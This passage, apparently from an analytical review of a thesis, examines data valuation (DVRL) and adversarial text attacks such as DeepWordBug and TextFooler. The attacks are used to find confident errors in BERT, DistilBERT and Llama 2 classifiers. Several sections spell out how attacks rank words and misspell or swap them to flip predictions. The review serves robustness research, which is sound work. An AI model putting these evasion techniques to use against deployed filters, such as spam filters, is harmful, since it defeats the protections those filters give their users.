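Accuracy also doesn't depend on confidence, so a validation error at 0.94 confidence counts the same as one at 0.54. The usual loss for classifiers, −log p, where p is the probability given to the right label, is 2.8 for the first error and 0.8 for the second. DVRL learns from this loss, so the values it gives training samples should be somewhat related to confident errors.

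That connection holds only for the kinds of text in the validation set. If one review in a thousand belongs to a blind spot, a random validation set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no such reviews. In that case, a training sample's value doesn't reflect how much it would help the model with them. Chen, who used validation sets of about this size, recommends research into data values designed for blind spots.

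### Typical, rare or similar to the validation set

Chen expected high-value samples to come from unusual or under-represented parts of the data, where blind spots are likely. Yoon and colleagues found that the samples with the highest DVRL values were typically "representative of the target task". Their inspection was informal, and the training and validation data came from the same source, but the finding still counts against Chen's expectation because a representative film review is unlikely to come from an under-represented part of the data.

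The two descriptions can both be right when the validation data differ from the training data. Yoon and colleagues forecast sales for four types of shop, and when they trained on all four types and validated on one, DVRL prioritized the samples from that type. They also trained a spam filter on emails and tested it on phone messages. Its accuracy was 68.4% when they treated all the emails equally, 86.4% with Shapley values and 90.3% with DVRL. The useful emails were presumably those most like phone messages, and such emails could be rare in the training data but typical of the target data.

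Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025), in *KAIROS*, propose a score that makes this relationship explicit. The first part of the score needs no model of the task and depends only on how similar a training sample x is to the other data:

score(x) = average similarity to the validation samples − average similarity to the other training samples.

A training sample has a high score when it lies in a region where validation samples are denser than training samples. In the invented example below, similarity is 1 between reviews of the same kind and 0 otherwise, so a training review's score is the share of validation reviews of its kind minus the share of training reviews of its kind.

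| Kind of review | Share of training set | Share of validation set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 80% | −0.10 |
| Foreign films | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| Sarcastic | 2% | 12% | +0.10 |

The sarcastic reviews rank first because the training set has too few of them, which is what Chen hoped a data value would detect. If the validation set had the same mixture as the training set, all three scores would be zero, however rare sarcasm was. Chen's film reviews came close to this case, since the training and validation reviews were from the same collection. The emails and phone messages tested the idea better, but that test required 317 labelled phone messages for validation, so value-based selection still requires labelling some new text.

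DVRL has no such formula, though Chen notes that it also favours samples that resemble the validation set.

The second part of Zhu and colleagues' score depends on labels, and it makes some blind spots harder to find. They train a classifier on the validation set and lower a training sample's score when this classifier gives the sample's label a low probability. For two labels, the penalty is √2 · (1 − p), where p is that probability. It is 0.14 when p is 0.9 and 1.27 when p is 0.1.

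The penalty is meant to catch mislabelled samples, but a hostile review full of praise words, correctly labelled negative, could also have a p of 0.1. It would then rank near the bottom with the mislabelled reviews, even though it comes from the kind of blind spot that lies inside another class. Yoon and colleagues likewise expect a good method to give mislabelled samples the lowest values, and they test DVRL by how well it does so. A method that does well on this test may also give low values to unusual texts that are correctly labelled.

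### Agreement between methods and models

Even methods with similar aims can choose different samples. LAVA, an earlier method, values a sample by its effect on the distance between the training and validation data. It approximates this effect to avoid recomputing the distance without each sample in turn. Zhu and colleagues found that only 60 of LAVA's 100 highest-valued samples were in the true top 100 according to exact leave-one-out, compared with 99 for their own method. These figures concern effects on the distance between datasets, so they don't measure how well either method identifies samples that matter to a classifier's accuracy.

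Evidence on whether values transfer between models is more encouraging. Schoch and colleagues computed Shapley-based values with simple classifiers, including logistic regression, and used them to choose which samples to remove when training other classifiers. Accuracy fell much as it had for the original classifier, even when the new classifier was a small neural network. Logistic regression was a particularly good source of values. Computing the values directly with the neural network would have taken nearly four months on one dataset.

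Those experiments used nine tabular and image datasets and no text. Similar falls in accuracy also do not prove that the same samples matter to both models, since removing different groups of useful samples can lower accuracy equally. Zhu and colleagues warn that scores from methods that examine a single trained model, such as influence functions, "can flip" when the model or its training settings change. Their warning is compatible with the experimental results, because Shapley values average over many training sets and so depend less on the quirks of one model. DVRL lies between these approaches, since it learns from many selections of samples but trains one estimator alongside one predictor.

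Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating scores without using the classifier that the training set is meant for. The scores therefore stay the same when a firm replaces that classifier, which is convenient for cleaning a dataset, but they cannot show which samples a particular classifier relies on.

### The substitute model in Chen's thesis

Chen could not run DVRL on BERT directly because it would have had to retrain BERT in every iteration. The thesis instead uses logistic regression as the predictor, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Its features were BERT embeddings, which are the numbers in BERT's last layer that represent a text. BERT had to compute them only once. Chen ran DVRL for 2,000 iterations, kept the values and discarded the logistic regression. Chen then attacked fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT classifiers,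 which had played no part in computing the values.

A high value in the thesis therefore means that a sample was useful to a simple classifier with fixed features. Fine-tuning changes the features, so a review that teaches BERT to recognise a form of sarcasm may be useless to logistic regression and get a low value if the original embeddings do not capture the sarcasm.

The transfer results partly support the shortcut. Schoch and colleagues also cite earlier work that successfully used a simple nearest-neighbour classifier on pretrained embeddings to value samples for other models, but their experiments did not include DVRL or fine-tuned language models. Chen acknowledges that the shortcut does not train the estimator and final predictor jointly. Yoon and colleagues consider joint training a main reason why DVRL beat Shapley values when the training and target data differed, as emails and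 phone messages do.

The values failed on one of Chen's four datasets, where the task was to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Removing high-value samples affected accuracy no more than removing low-value ones. Chen left this dataset out of the later experiments and suggests that the task was too hard or the training set too large (116,000 samples). The substitute model is another possible cause. If logistic regression cannot do the task from fixed embeddings, its validation loss carries little information about which samples help.

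The values also varied between runs with identical settings. Chen reports that the order of the samples stayed "relatively consistent", without giving a figure, and concludes that the variation mattered little because the attacks used only the highest-valued samples. That does not follow, because the highest-valued samples can change greatly while the overall order stays almost the same. If the 500 highest-valued reviews out of 25,000 swapped places with the next 500, the rank correlation between the two lists would still be 0.9999, but none of the original top 500 would still be in the top 500. Chen fixed the random seed so that others could reproduce the results, but this does not show that the resulting ranking is better than the rankings other seeds would give.

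The values themselves were less stable than their order. Chen recalculated them after adding synthetic samples to the training set. For the paraphrase task, they ranged from 0.23 to 0.52 with one set of synthetic samples and from 0.01 to 0.9 with another. For the film reviews, one set gave values that were all just above 0.5 and within a few hundredths of each other, so the estimator would have used almost every review about half the time. Such differences matter most for value-weighted retraining, which multiplies each sample's loss by its value. Values from 0.01 to 0.9 make some samples count ninety times as much as others, but the weighting has almost no effect when all the values are just above 0.5.

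## Small text changes as a test for confident errors

An attack is an automatic search for a small change to a text that makes the classifier predict another label and is meant to leave the true label unchanged. Researchers built such attacks mainly to test security, for instance whether a spammer could get past a filter by misspelling a few words. The spammer only needs the filter to be wrong, regardless of how confident it is. A search for unknown unknowns needs confident errors, so the standard attacks do not quite suit it.

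### The parts of an attack

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation of an open-source Python library for natural language processing (NLP), divides an attack into four parts. The goal defines success, such as a prediction that differs from the true label. The transformation produces candidate changes, such as misspellings of a word. The constraints rule out candidates that alter the text too much. The search method determines which words to change first.

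In the page's example, a neural network correctly labelled 157 of 200 short film reviews. An attack that misspells words changed the prediction on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 of the 200 reviews correctly labelled, an accuracy of 14.5% under attack. The attack altered 15.5% of the words on average, or about three in a 19-word review.

TextAttack did not attack the other 43 reviews, because it skips any text that the classifier already mislabels. This is sensible when measuring resistance to attack, but it leaves errors on unaltered text out of the count. Chen's spam classifier, for example, was already wrong on 62.9% of the phone messages. Its mean confidence was 95.5%, so no more than about 13% of its predictions can have had confidence below 0.65. At least about half of all the messages, roughly 2,800, must therefore have been unknown unknowns before any attack.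 Chen reports 1,684 for this classifier, counting only messages on which an attack changed the prediction.

### Misspelling words with DeepWordBug

Chen used DeepWordBug, the attack that Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced. It first estimates how much each word contributes to the prediction. Let F be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and let x₁ … xₙ be the words of the text. The scores for word i are

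head(xᵢ) = F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

tail(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ),

combined(xᵢ) = head(xᵢ) + λ · tail(xᵢ).

The head score is what the word adds to the text before it, the tail score is what it adds to the text after it, and λ sets the weight of the tail score. "Black-box" means the attacker doesn't need the classifier's internal weights. The formulas do use the classifier's confidence, so the attack would not work on a classifier that returned only labels, although Chen says the attack needs no knowledge of that confidence.

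An example is the positive review "Slow start, superb ending". All the probabilities below are invented. The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 for an empty text, and λ is 1.

| Word | F, text up to and including the word | Head score | F, text from the word onwards | Tail score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.06 | −0.26 |
| start | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.94 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
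| superb | 0.84 | +0.56 | 0.95 | +0.43 | +0.99 |
| ending | 0.88 | +0.04 | 0.52 | +0.02 | +0.06 |

"Superb" ranks first, so the attack changes it first. DeepWordBug can swap two neighbouring letters, substitute a random letter, delete a letter or insert one. Suppose the probability of "positive" falls from 0.88 to 0.41 with "supreb", 0.46 with "sukerb", 0.55 with "suerb" and 0.52 with "supxerb". The attack keeps "supreb" because it lowers the probability most. The classifier now predicts "negative" with 0.59 confidence, so the attack ends.

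Scoring the four words took eight queries to the classifier. Scoring a film review of average length, 230 words, would take 460. The TextAttack library's version of DeepWordBug replaces the head and tail scores with a ranking that needs fewer queries. It replaces one word at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word and measures the effect on the prediction. When Lippmann and colleagues used this version to attack BERT, each film review took 199 queries on average. At that rate, attacking all 25,000 training reviews would take about 5 million queries.

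Chen limited the total edit distance to 30, counting each inserted, deleted or substituted letter as 1. The attack also could not change a word twice or alter very common words such as "the". In a long review of 230 words, this limit lets at most 30 words change. In a ten-word phone message, it allows a misspelling in every word except the very common ones. A limit based on the share of words changed would treat the two kinds of text more equally.

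### Replacing words with TextFooler

Lippmann and colleagues also used TextFooler, a 2019 attack that replaces whole words. For each word it targets, TextFooler collects the words with the most similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from how people use words. For "superb", the candidates might be "excellent", "splendid" and "superbly". A part-of-speech check removes "superbly", because an adverb cannot replace an adjective. The attack then puts each remaining candidate into the review and uses a second model to measure how similar the new text is to the original. It discards texts that fall below a set similarity and runs the classifier on the rest.

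Both checks are approximate. Words used in similar ways do not always mean the same thing, and the second model can be wrong about the meaning of a sentence. In TextAttack, TextFooler otherwise has the same search method and goal as DeepWordBug.

### Stopping at the decision boundary

An attack with that goal can succeed without finding a confident error. TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* explains that the standard attack lowers the score of the correct label "until it is no longer the predicted label". TextAttack's source code confirms this and requires only that the highest-scoring label differ from the true one, so the wrong label may have a confidence of 0.51 or 0.99.

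The attack stops whether the last change pushes the wrong label's confidence just past 0.5 or far past it. A misspelling that lowers the correct label's probability from 0.52 to 0.47 gives the wrong label a confidence of only 0.53, while one that lowers it from 0.70 to 0.06 gives the wrong label a confidence of 0.94.

In Chen's baseline classifier for film reviews, 7,361 (42%) of the errors that the attack caused were known unknowns. Errors generally became rarer as confidence rose, but peaked again at 0.9 and above. On the paraphrase task, 736 of the 1,123 errors (66%) were known unknowns. On the phone messages, the attack changed about 1,770 predictions, judging by the fall in accuracy, and roughly 95% of the resulting errors were unknown unknowns. The same attack with the same goal can therefore produce mostly low-confidence errors or mostly confident ones, depending on the classifier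 and the text.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) presents a method for detecting attacked texts that starts from earlier research placing successful attacks near decision boundaries. That location is partly a product of the stopping rule, because a search that stops at the first wrong prediction would tend to find errors near the boundary even if the classifier also had blind spots far from it.

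An attack aimed at confident errors would continue until the wrong label reached τ. TextAttack's `target_max_score` option requires the correct label's score to fall below a chosen value. With two labels, setting it to 0.35 means the wrong label's score must exceed 0.65. On the invented review, the attack would move on from "supreb" to the next word in the ranking. If "enidng" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.41 to 0.33, the wrong label would have a confidence of 0.67, and the error would be an unknown unknown.

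This option can fail when there are more than two labels. A three-label classifier might give the correct label a probability of 0.34 and each of the others 0.33. TextAttack would record a success because 0.34 is below 0.35, although the prediction is still right. For such tasks, the goal should require some wrong label to have a probability of at least τ.

Each extra change past the boundary requires more queries and makes it less likely that the review keeps its true label. The number of unknown unknowns also depends on how many changes the investigator allows, since enough misspellings might push almost any review past 0.65. A fairer test would fix the number of changes and record the highest confidence that a wrong label reaches. An error at 0.94 after one misspelling is more informative than an error at 0.66 after fifteen.

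Counting every successful attack can also hide differences between classifiers. Lippmann and colleagues used TextFooler on 1,725 sentence pairs from the paraphrase task. BERT's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 9.8%, and Llama 2's from 90.8% to 13.9%. The attack changed slightly more of Llama 2's correct predictions (about 1,330, compared with 1,250 for BERT), but BERT had 952 unknown unknowns and Llama 2 had 301. This suggests that Llama 2, the larger model, was about as easy to fool but much less confident when it was wrong.

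The figures need some caution because the paper's attack success rates do not match its accuracies. A fall in accuracy from 82.4% to 9.8% is a success rate of 88% by TextAttack's definition, but the paper gives 72%. A mistake of this size would be unlikely to explain the large difference in unknown unknowns between the two models.

### Whether the true label survives

TextFooler's developers required that people give an altered text the same label as the original, that it have the same meaning, and that it read naturally. Only the first requirement is needed to count errors correctly, but meeting the other two makes it less likely that people would label the altered text differently.

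Lippmann and colleagues inspected 100 randomly chosen altered texts and found that none of their true labels had changed. This is good evidence that changed labels were uncommon in their experiments, but not that there were none. If 3% of all the altered texts had a changed label, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. They also report one result for both attacks and all three tasks together, so the rate of changed labels could be higher for a particular attack and task.

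Other human judgements are less favourable. In surveys about TextFooler and a similar synonym attack, people often found that the alterations had changed a text's meaning or made it look suspicious. A grammar checker found 39% more errors in the altered texts than in the originals, including many types of error that people almost never make.

These findings are compatible because a text can change in meaning and keep its label. In an example from Lippmann and colleagues, TextFooler replaced "haphazard" with "thoughtless" in a complaint about how a film used its footage. A participant in their study thought the two words differed, since haphazard can be intentional. But both words are criticisms, so the review is still negative.

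In paraphrase tasks, a small change is more likely to alter the correct label. Suppose the two sentences are "The firm fired its director" and "The firm dismissed its director". An attack might replace "dismissed" with "ignored", a synonym in another sense of the word. A classifier that then labelled the sentences as different in meaning would be right, but the attack would record an error. Lippmann and colleagues mention a real alteration that changed "June 15" to "John 15", which one participant recognised as a reference to a Bible verse. The change preserves the meaning only if the reader takes it for a typing error.

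A misspelling can also reverse the meaning, as when deleting one letter turns "Never dull" into "ever dull". If the task has two labels and the classifier labelled the original text correctly, a change to the text has four possible outcomes.

| | Prediction changes | Prediction stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| True label survives | A real error, counted as an error | A correct prediction, counted as correct |
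| True label changes | A correct prediction, counted as an error | A real error, counted as correct |

A changed label can therefore add false errors and hide real ones. If 3% of the recorded unknown unknowns in Chen's film-review baseline had a changed label, about 300 of the 10,024 would be false. The best retrained classifier had only 173 fewer unknown unknowns than the baseline. False errors would not affect the percentage reduction if they made up the same share of both classifiers' totals. But a small difference in that share could create or remove an improvement of this size, so comparing the classifiers requires checking altered texts from each.

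### Unusual input or a blind spot

Even if the correct label stays the same after the change, the error may show only that the classifier cannot recover the misspelt word. BERT splits a word that is not in its vocabulary, such as "supreb", into fragments, and the classifier may then treat the review much as if "superb" were missing. Predicting "negative" from "Slow start" and "ending" alone would be reasonable.

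A researcher could check this by deleting "superb" and seeing whether the prediction changes in the same way. If it does, the classifier has a problem with spelling, and the error is weak evidence of how it handles film reviews that mix criticism with praise. Attacking 500 reviews might then find 500 examples of the same weakness, the kind of repetition that Bansal and Weld criticised in earlier searches. Applying the same number of misspellings to randomly chosen words would provide another comparison.

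According to TextAttack's documentation, researchers are concerned that a spellchecker, or a model trained to correct typos, may be quite effective against such attacks. A firm that corrected spelling before classification might remove many of these unknown unknowns without retraining the classifier. Any errors that remained would be more interesting.

Whether misspelt text is realistic depends on the task. When Lippmann and colleagues attacked BERT with DeepWordBug, it misspelt 6.4% of the words in the film reviews, or about 15 words in an average review, which would be unusual in a real one. But spammers have a reason to misspell words deliberately, so a spam filter that fails on misspellings has a serious weakness. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) describes an attack that takes its misspellings from people's writing, which makes it a more realistic test than random letter changes.

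There is also evidence that a classifier's internal representation is less stable for attacked texts than for ordinary ones. Tuck and Verma attacked two language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, with DeepWordBug, TextFooler and a third method. They hid one word at a time and measured how far the model's representation of the whole text moved. It moved about 1.9 times as far for attacked texts as for ordinary ones. The ratio was nearly the same when they hid randomly chosen words, so the instability was not confined to the words that mattered most to the prediction. They report that a detector based on these measurements identified attacked texts with over 85% accuracy.

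If a program can usually distinguish attacked texts from ordinary ones, the classifier's errors on the two may have different causes. They could still share a cause, since an unusual text can expose a real gap in the training data. Synonym replacement seems more likely than misspelling to expose such a gap, because the altered review still consists of ordinary words that a spellchecker wouldn't change.

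### Newer attacks and newer classifiers

Some attacks use a language model to choose the replacement words. BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context, and CLARE, another attack in TextAttack, uses RoBERTa to replace, insert or merge words. This should produce more grammatical text than a synonym list does, but a word can fit the context and have the opposite meaning, as "dreadful" does when it replaces "superb" between "Slow start" and "ending". CLARE therefore also checks that the whole sentence stays similar to the original, as TextFooler does.

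The search can also become very large. BERT-Attack uses up to 48 candidate replacements for each fragment of a word, so a word with four fragments has up to 48⁴ combinations, about 5.3 million. Tuck and Verma avoided this by using a simplified version that replaces whole words.

A large language model could instead rewrite the entire review, which would avoid the stilted phrasing that comes from replacing words one by one. But with so many changes, an investigator could not easily tell which ones had caused the error. Someone would still have to check the label. A second language model could save that labour, but it might make the same mistakes as the first about what the text means.

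Fine-tuned classifiers remain easy to fool. Tuck and Verma cite attack success rates that often exceed 90% against transformers, the family of models that includes BERT and Llama. They also describe Charmer, a character-level attack from 2024, as highly successful against BERT and large language models. Those rates include all changed predictions, whatever the model's confidence, so they don't show how many of the errors were unknown unknowns. RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, the models in Tuck and Verma's experiments, date from 2019 and 2021 and are much smaller than the leading language models of 2026.

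The standard goal may not apply when a large language model classifies text by writing its answer. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to choose from a list of emotions including "Joy" but answers "Happy", which is not on the list. An attack that stopped at any change in the written label would count "Happy" as an error even if the correct answer was "Joy". To search such a model for confident errors, an investigator would have to decide which answers count as the same label and combine their probabilities before comparing the result with τ.

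## Attacking high-value samples compared with attacking random ones

An investigator who has time to attack only part of a training set could choose the texts at random. Chen expected high-value samples to be better targets. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Blind spots come from kinds of text that are rare in the training set.
2. A high data value is a sign that a sample belongs to one of those kinds.
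3. Attacking such samples exposes the blind spots around them.
4. So attacking high-value samples finds confident errors better than attacking random samples does.

The thesis has little direct evidence on the premises, so most of it has to come from other research.

### Rare text as the cause of blind spots

Some blind spots arise because inputs are rare, but a classifier that is too simple for its task or lacks an important variable can make errors on common inputs too.

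Chen gives the example of a classifier that learns dog breeds from photographs of adult dogs, then confidently labels a puppy of another breed as a Labrador. Missing data cause this error, but value-based selection would not help because the training set contains no puppy photographs to value or attack. The method can start only from kinds of input that appear at least a few times in the training set. An attack cannot turn these into a missing kind of input, since changing 30 letters in a long email will not make it a phone message.

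The classifier has also been fine-tuned on every sample under attack, which pushes it towards the right label on those exact texts, including the rare ones. It may therefore label a rare review and very similar texts correctly, with the blind spot starting only at texts that differ more.

### What a high value indicates

Yoon and colleagues, whose valuation method the thesis uses, say four kinds of training sample should get lower priority: those that are mislabelled, those from a different distribution (such as another place or time), those that are noisy, and those whose label is much more common in training than in testing. Giving low priority to samples from a different distribution is nearly the opposite of what the argument requires. The point about over-represented labels gives the argument some support, because lowering their priority raises that of under-represented ones. But this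 applies only when the training and target data differ, and the film reviews all came from one collection.

Chen cites research showing that data valuation can identify unusual or biased samples. But a method could do this by giving them the lowest values, in which case those would be the samples to attack. Chen never attacked the lowest-value samples, so the thesis cannot show which end of the ranking is closer to the classifier's blind spots.

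Before using the values, Chen checked them by removing samples from the training set and measuring accuracy again. Removing the lowest-valued film reviews made little difference. Removing the highest-valued ones lowered accuracy, but only after about 28% of the training set was gone. The values therefore carry information about usefulness. But if a model performs as well without its 7,000 most valuable reviews, the training set probably contains others that can replace them, which would be unexpected if valuable reviews were rare. This evidence is only suggestive, since losing a rare kind of review might barely affect overall accuracy.

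Measuring how far each training review is from its nearest neighbours would show more directly whether high-value reviews are more isolated than random ones. Chen had the embeddings for this but compared the values of synthetic and original samples instead. With value-based selection, the synthetic film reviews had higher values than the originals, while the synthetic sentence pairs for the paraphrase task (MRPC) had lower ones. Chen suggests that higher values may mean the new samples are more useful, and that lower values may mean they have made a rare kind of text common. Either explanation could be right, but the comparison does not test the method if both outcomes count in its favour.

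### Whether attacks lead to blind spots

If texts near a blind spot are easy to attack, different attacks should find the same texts easy. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far they agree. They defined the difficulty of attacking a text x as the size of the smallest change that works:

δ(x) = min d(x, x′),

where the minimum runs over every altered text x′ that changes the prediction and that the attack's rules allow. The distance d compares the embeddings of the two texts and is 0 when they point in the same direction. A text with a small δ is easy to attack.

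They used this measure to rank tweets labelled with one of six emotions and sentences from film reviews, once with TextFooler and once with BAE, an attack that uses BERT to suggest replacement words. Across three classifiers and both datasets, the rank correlation between the two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Four attacks each fooled the classifiers on 61–85% of the film sentences the classifiers had labelled correctly, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96–98% of them.

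Raina and Gales attribute the disagreement to the attacks' different rules. One attack may allow a synonym that another forbids, so the smallest successful change to the same sentence differs between them. How easy a text is to attack then depends heavily on the attack and may reveal little about gaps in the training data. The study does not rule out a connection with blind spots, because it counted all changed predictions, whatever their confidence, and did not include DeepWordBug, the attack used in the thesis. The attacks also agreed somewhat on which film sentences were hardest to change.

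The same study suggests a more direct way to choose targets. Raina and Gales trained a small neural network to predict from a text's embedding whether TextFooler could easily change the classifier's prediction. They scored the network by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged texts that are easy to attack with the share of easy texts that get flagged. On an unfamiliar classifier, the network scored 0.46 for film sentences, compared with 0.24 for flagging the texts with the lowest confidence. For tweets, the scores were 0.52 and 0.46. The network was trained on the results of earlier attacks, which aren't needed to calculate data values. Its advantage disappeared when the attack changed to BAE, so a selection rule that beats random choice with one attack may not beat it with another.

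### How much selection could gain

Even if all three premises were true, the advantage over random selection could be small, because attacks succeed so often. DeepWordBug changed 74% of the correct predictions that Chen's baseline classifier made on the film reviews in the test set.

Suppose that 5% of training reviews lie near a blind spot, and that attacks produce an unknown unknown on 60% of those reviews and 40% of the others. A hundred attacks on random reviews would produce 41 unknown unknowns on average, 3 of them from blind spots. If high-value reviews were twice as likely to lie near a blind spot, a hundred attacks on them would produce 42, with 6 from blind spots. Value-based selection would double the number of useful discoveries but raise the total by only one. An investigator who counted only the total would miss this benefit, and would have to pick out the 6 useful errors from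 the 42 to make use of them.

High-value samples may also resemble each other, so attacking them in order could reveal the same weakness repeatedly, a fault Bansal and Weld found in earlier searches.

### The pipeline in the thesis

Chen built value-based selection into a longer procedure for repairing a classifier:

1. Compute a data value for every training sample.
2. Fine-tune a classifier on the original training set and attack the samples with DeepWordBug, starting with the highest-valued, until the number of unknown unknowns reaches 1% of the size of the training set.
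3. For each unknown unknown, show the original and altered texts to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model, and ask for a hypothesis about the cause of the error. Then ask for a second hypothesis about a different possible weakness. The model writes one new labelled text for each hypothesis, so the synthetic samples amount to about 2% of the training set.
4. Add the synthetic samples to the training set and compute all the data values again.
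5. Fine-tune a new copy of the pretrained model on the extended training set, multiplying each sample's loss by its new value.

The use of hypotheses comes from *Illuminating Blind Spots* (2024) by Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, two of whom supervised the thesis. In one of their examples, an attack replaced "sad" with "dejected" in a message from an unhappy person. The classifier's prediction changed from negative (0.98 confidence) to positive (0.94 confidence). The language model's hypothesis was that the classifier is sensitive to less common word choices. A synthetic sample based on it might be another unhappy message with an unusual word for sadness.

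DeepWordBug changes letters, so many of the hypotheses in the thesis were presumably about misspelling. Chen acknowledges that this limited the variety of the synthetic samples. It may also have reduced any effect of choosing high-value samples, because a misspelt high-value review and a misspelt random review could lead the language model to a similar hypothesis.

The last step is value-weighted retraining. For N samples with values vᵢ and losses Lᵢ, it minimises

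(1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ · Lᵢ.

If two reviews each have a loss of 2 and their values are 0.9 and 0.3, they contribute 1.8 and 0.6 to the sum. Correcting the review with the higher value can therefore reduce the sum by three times as much.

Chen compared six training conditions, using each of three training sets with and without weighting. The sets were the original, one with synthetic samples based on randomly selected samples, and one with synthetic samples based on samples selected by value. After training, Chen attacked the test set with DeepWordBug and counted the unknown unknowns.

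### Results on film reviews and paraphrases

The accuracies below are for unaltered test texts. The counts are unknown unknowns (UUs) after the attack, at τ = 0.65.

| Training condition | IMDb accuracy | IMDb mean confidence | IMDb UUs | MRPC accuracy | MRPC mean confidence | MRPC UUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data (baseline) | 92.2% | 77.8% | 10,024 | 81.0% | 83.3% | 387 |
| Original data, weighted | 92.1% | 75.3% | 9,902 | 69.9% | 75.4% | 337 |
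| Random selection | 92.3% | 78.2% | 9,978 | 81.7% | 84.0% | 371 |
| Random selection, weighted | 92.3% | 75.8% | 9,851 | 81.5% | 83.6% | 387 |
| Value-based selection | 92.2% | 75.8% | 10,404 | 81.5% | 82.9% | 421 |
| Value-based selection, weighted | 92.2% | 74.7% | 9,906 | 67.4% | 73.3% | 313 |

Without weighting, value-based selection did worse than random selection on both tasks. It also did worse than the baseline, which added no synthetic samples. Random selection improved on the baseline only slightly, by 0.5% on the film reviews and 4% on the paraphrases.

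After value-based selection, the attack produced more unknown unknowns on the film reviews because it fooled the classifier more often, causing 18,529 errors compared with 17,385 for the baseline. The share of errors with confidence of at least 0.65 was slightly lower, at 56% compared with 58%. Chen suggests that the synthetic samples may have concentrated on one blind spot, while random selection gave a more varied set. That is plausible, and grouping the synthetic samples by similarity would have tested it.

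With weighting, random selection produced the fewest unknown unknowns on the film reviews, 1.7% below the baseline. On the paraphrase dataset, MRPC, value-based selection with weighting produced the fewest, 19% below the baseline, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 67.4%. About two thirds of the test pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "same meaning" would be nearly as accurate.

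### Why the order reverses at 0.9

Counting only errors with at least 0.9 confidence changes the order of the six conditions on the film reviews. Value-based selection with weighting then had the fewest errors, 2,792, which is 20% fewer than the baseline's 3,503. The approximate figures are estimates from the fall in accuracy under attack.

| Confidence in the wrong label | Baseline | Value-based selection, weighted |
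|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 7,361 | about 8,700 |
| 0.65 to 0.90 | 6,521 | 7,114 |
| 0.90 and above | 3,503 | 2,792 |
| All errors caused by the attack | 17,385 | about 18,600 |

The attack caused about 1,200 more errors than it did for the baseline, but the classifier was less confident in them. The number of errors with confidence above 0.9 fell by 711, while the number between 0.65 and 0.9 rose by 593, so the total above 0.65 fell by only 118.

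A method therefore does better at the 0.9 threshold if it lowers very high scores, even if the classifier makes more mistakes. At the 0.65 threshold, a method does better if it prevents errors or moves their scores from just above 0.65 to just below. Chen recommends value-based selection to users who care about errors above 0.9, and random selection to those who care about errors above 0.65.

The reduction could be useful to a firm that sends every prediction with confidence below 0.9 to a person, because staff would see more of the errors. But mean confidence fell from 77.8% to 74.7%, so staff would probably also have more correct predictions to check. Chen does not report how many correct predictions were above 0.9, which a firm would need to know to judge whether the extra checking was worthwhile.

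The paraphrase task does not show the same pattern. When Chen raised the threshold to 0.8, value-based selection had 4 unknown unknowns without weighting and 76 with it. Weighting reduced the number of errors above 0.65 confidence but increased the number above 0.8. The recommendation for high thresholds therefore rests on the film reviews and the email classifier. Chen tested the email classifier on phone messages and did not include a random-selection condition.

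The size of the advantage over random selection at 0.9 is also uncertain. In the conclusion, Chen reports that random selection combined with weighting gave a 12.4% reduction on the film reviews and a 21.1% reduction for the email classifier. But Chen never ran that combination on the email classifier, and the 21.1% matches the result there for weighting alone. The conclusion also reports a 13.9% reduction on the paraphrases, where the results show no reduction for the combination and 12.9% for weighting alone. The 12.4% may therefore also be the result for weighting alone.

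### The apparent gain on paraphrases

TextAttack skips any text that the classifier already gets wrong, so a less accurate classifier leaves fewer texts to attack. A fair comparison of classifiers therefore divides the count by the number of texts that each one labelled correctly before the attack. The table does this for the 1,725 test pairs in MRPC.

| Training condition | UUs | Correct before the attack | UUs per 100 correct |
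|---|---|---|---|
| Original data (baseline) | 387 | 1,397 | 27.7 |
| Original data, weighted | 337 | 1,206 | 27.9 |
| Random selection | 371 | 1,409 | 26.3 |
| Random selection, weighted | 387 | 1,406 | 27.5 |
| Value-based selection | 421 | 1,406 | 29.9 |
| Value-based selection, weighted | 313 | 1,163 | 26.9 |

The 19% reduction shrinks to 3%. At the baseline's rate, 1,163 correct predictions would have led to 322 unknown unknowns, so the lower accuracy accounts for 65 of the 74 that disappeared. Random selection without weighting now has the lowest rate, and weighting the original data no longer shows a benefit.

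The loss of accuracy seems to have mattered more than the loss of confidence that Chen blames, because 35% of the errors that the attack caused were unknown unknowns, about the same as the baseline's 34%. The classifier with the lowest count also made about 235 more errors than the baseline on unaltered pairs, which the count excludes.

### Whether the data values caused the effect of weighting

Chen concludes that weighting reduced the number of unknown unknowns in every setting and recommends always using it. But in the paraphrase results, weighting raised the number from 371 to 387 after random selection.

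On the film reviews, random selection with weighting had the fewest unknown unknowns at 0.65, but it used the set of values that were all just above 0.5 and so hardly distinguished one review from another. Even so, accuracy under attack fell from 24.9% to 21.5%, and mean confidence from 78.2% to 75.8%.

Multiplying every loss by about 0.5 could have caused some of this. In plain gradient descent, it halves the size of each training step, and a classifier trained with smaller steps for the same two passes through the data may end up less confident. Many optimisers rescale their steps, which would remove most of that effect and leave chance differences between training runs as the most likely cause. Either way, the best result at 0.65 provides little evidence about whether data values are useful.

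### Weaknesses in the comparison

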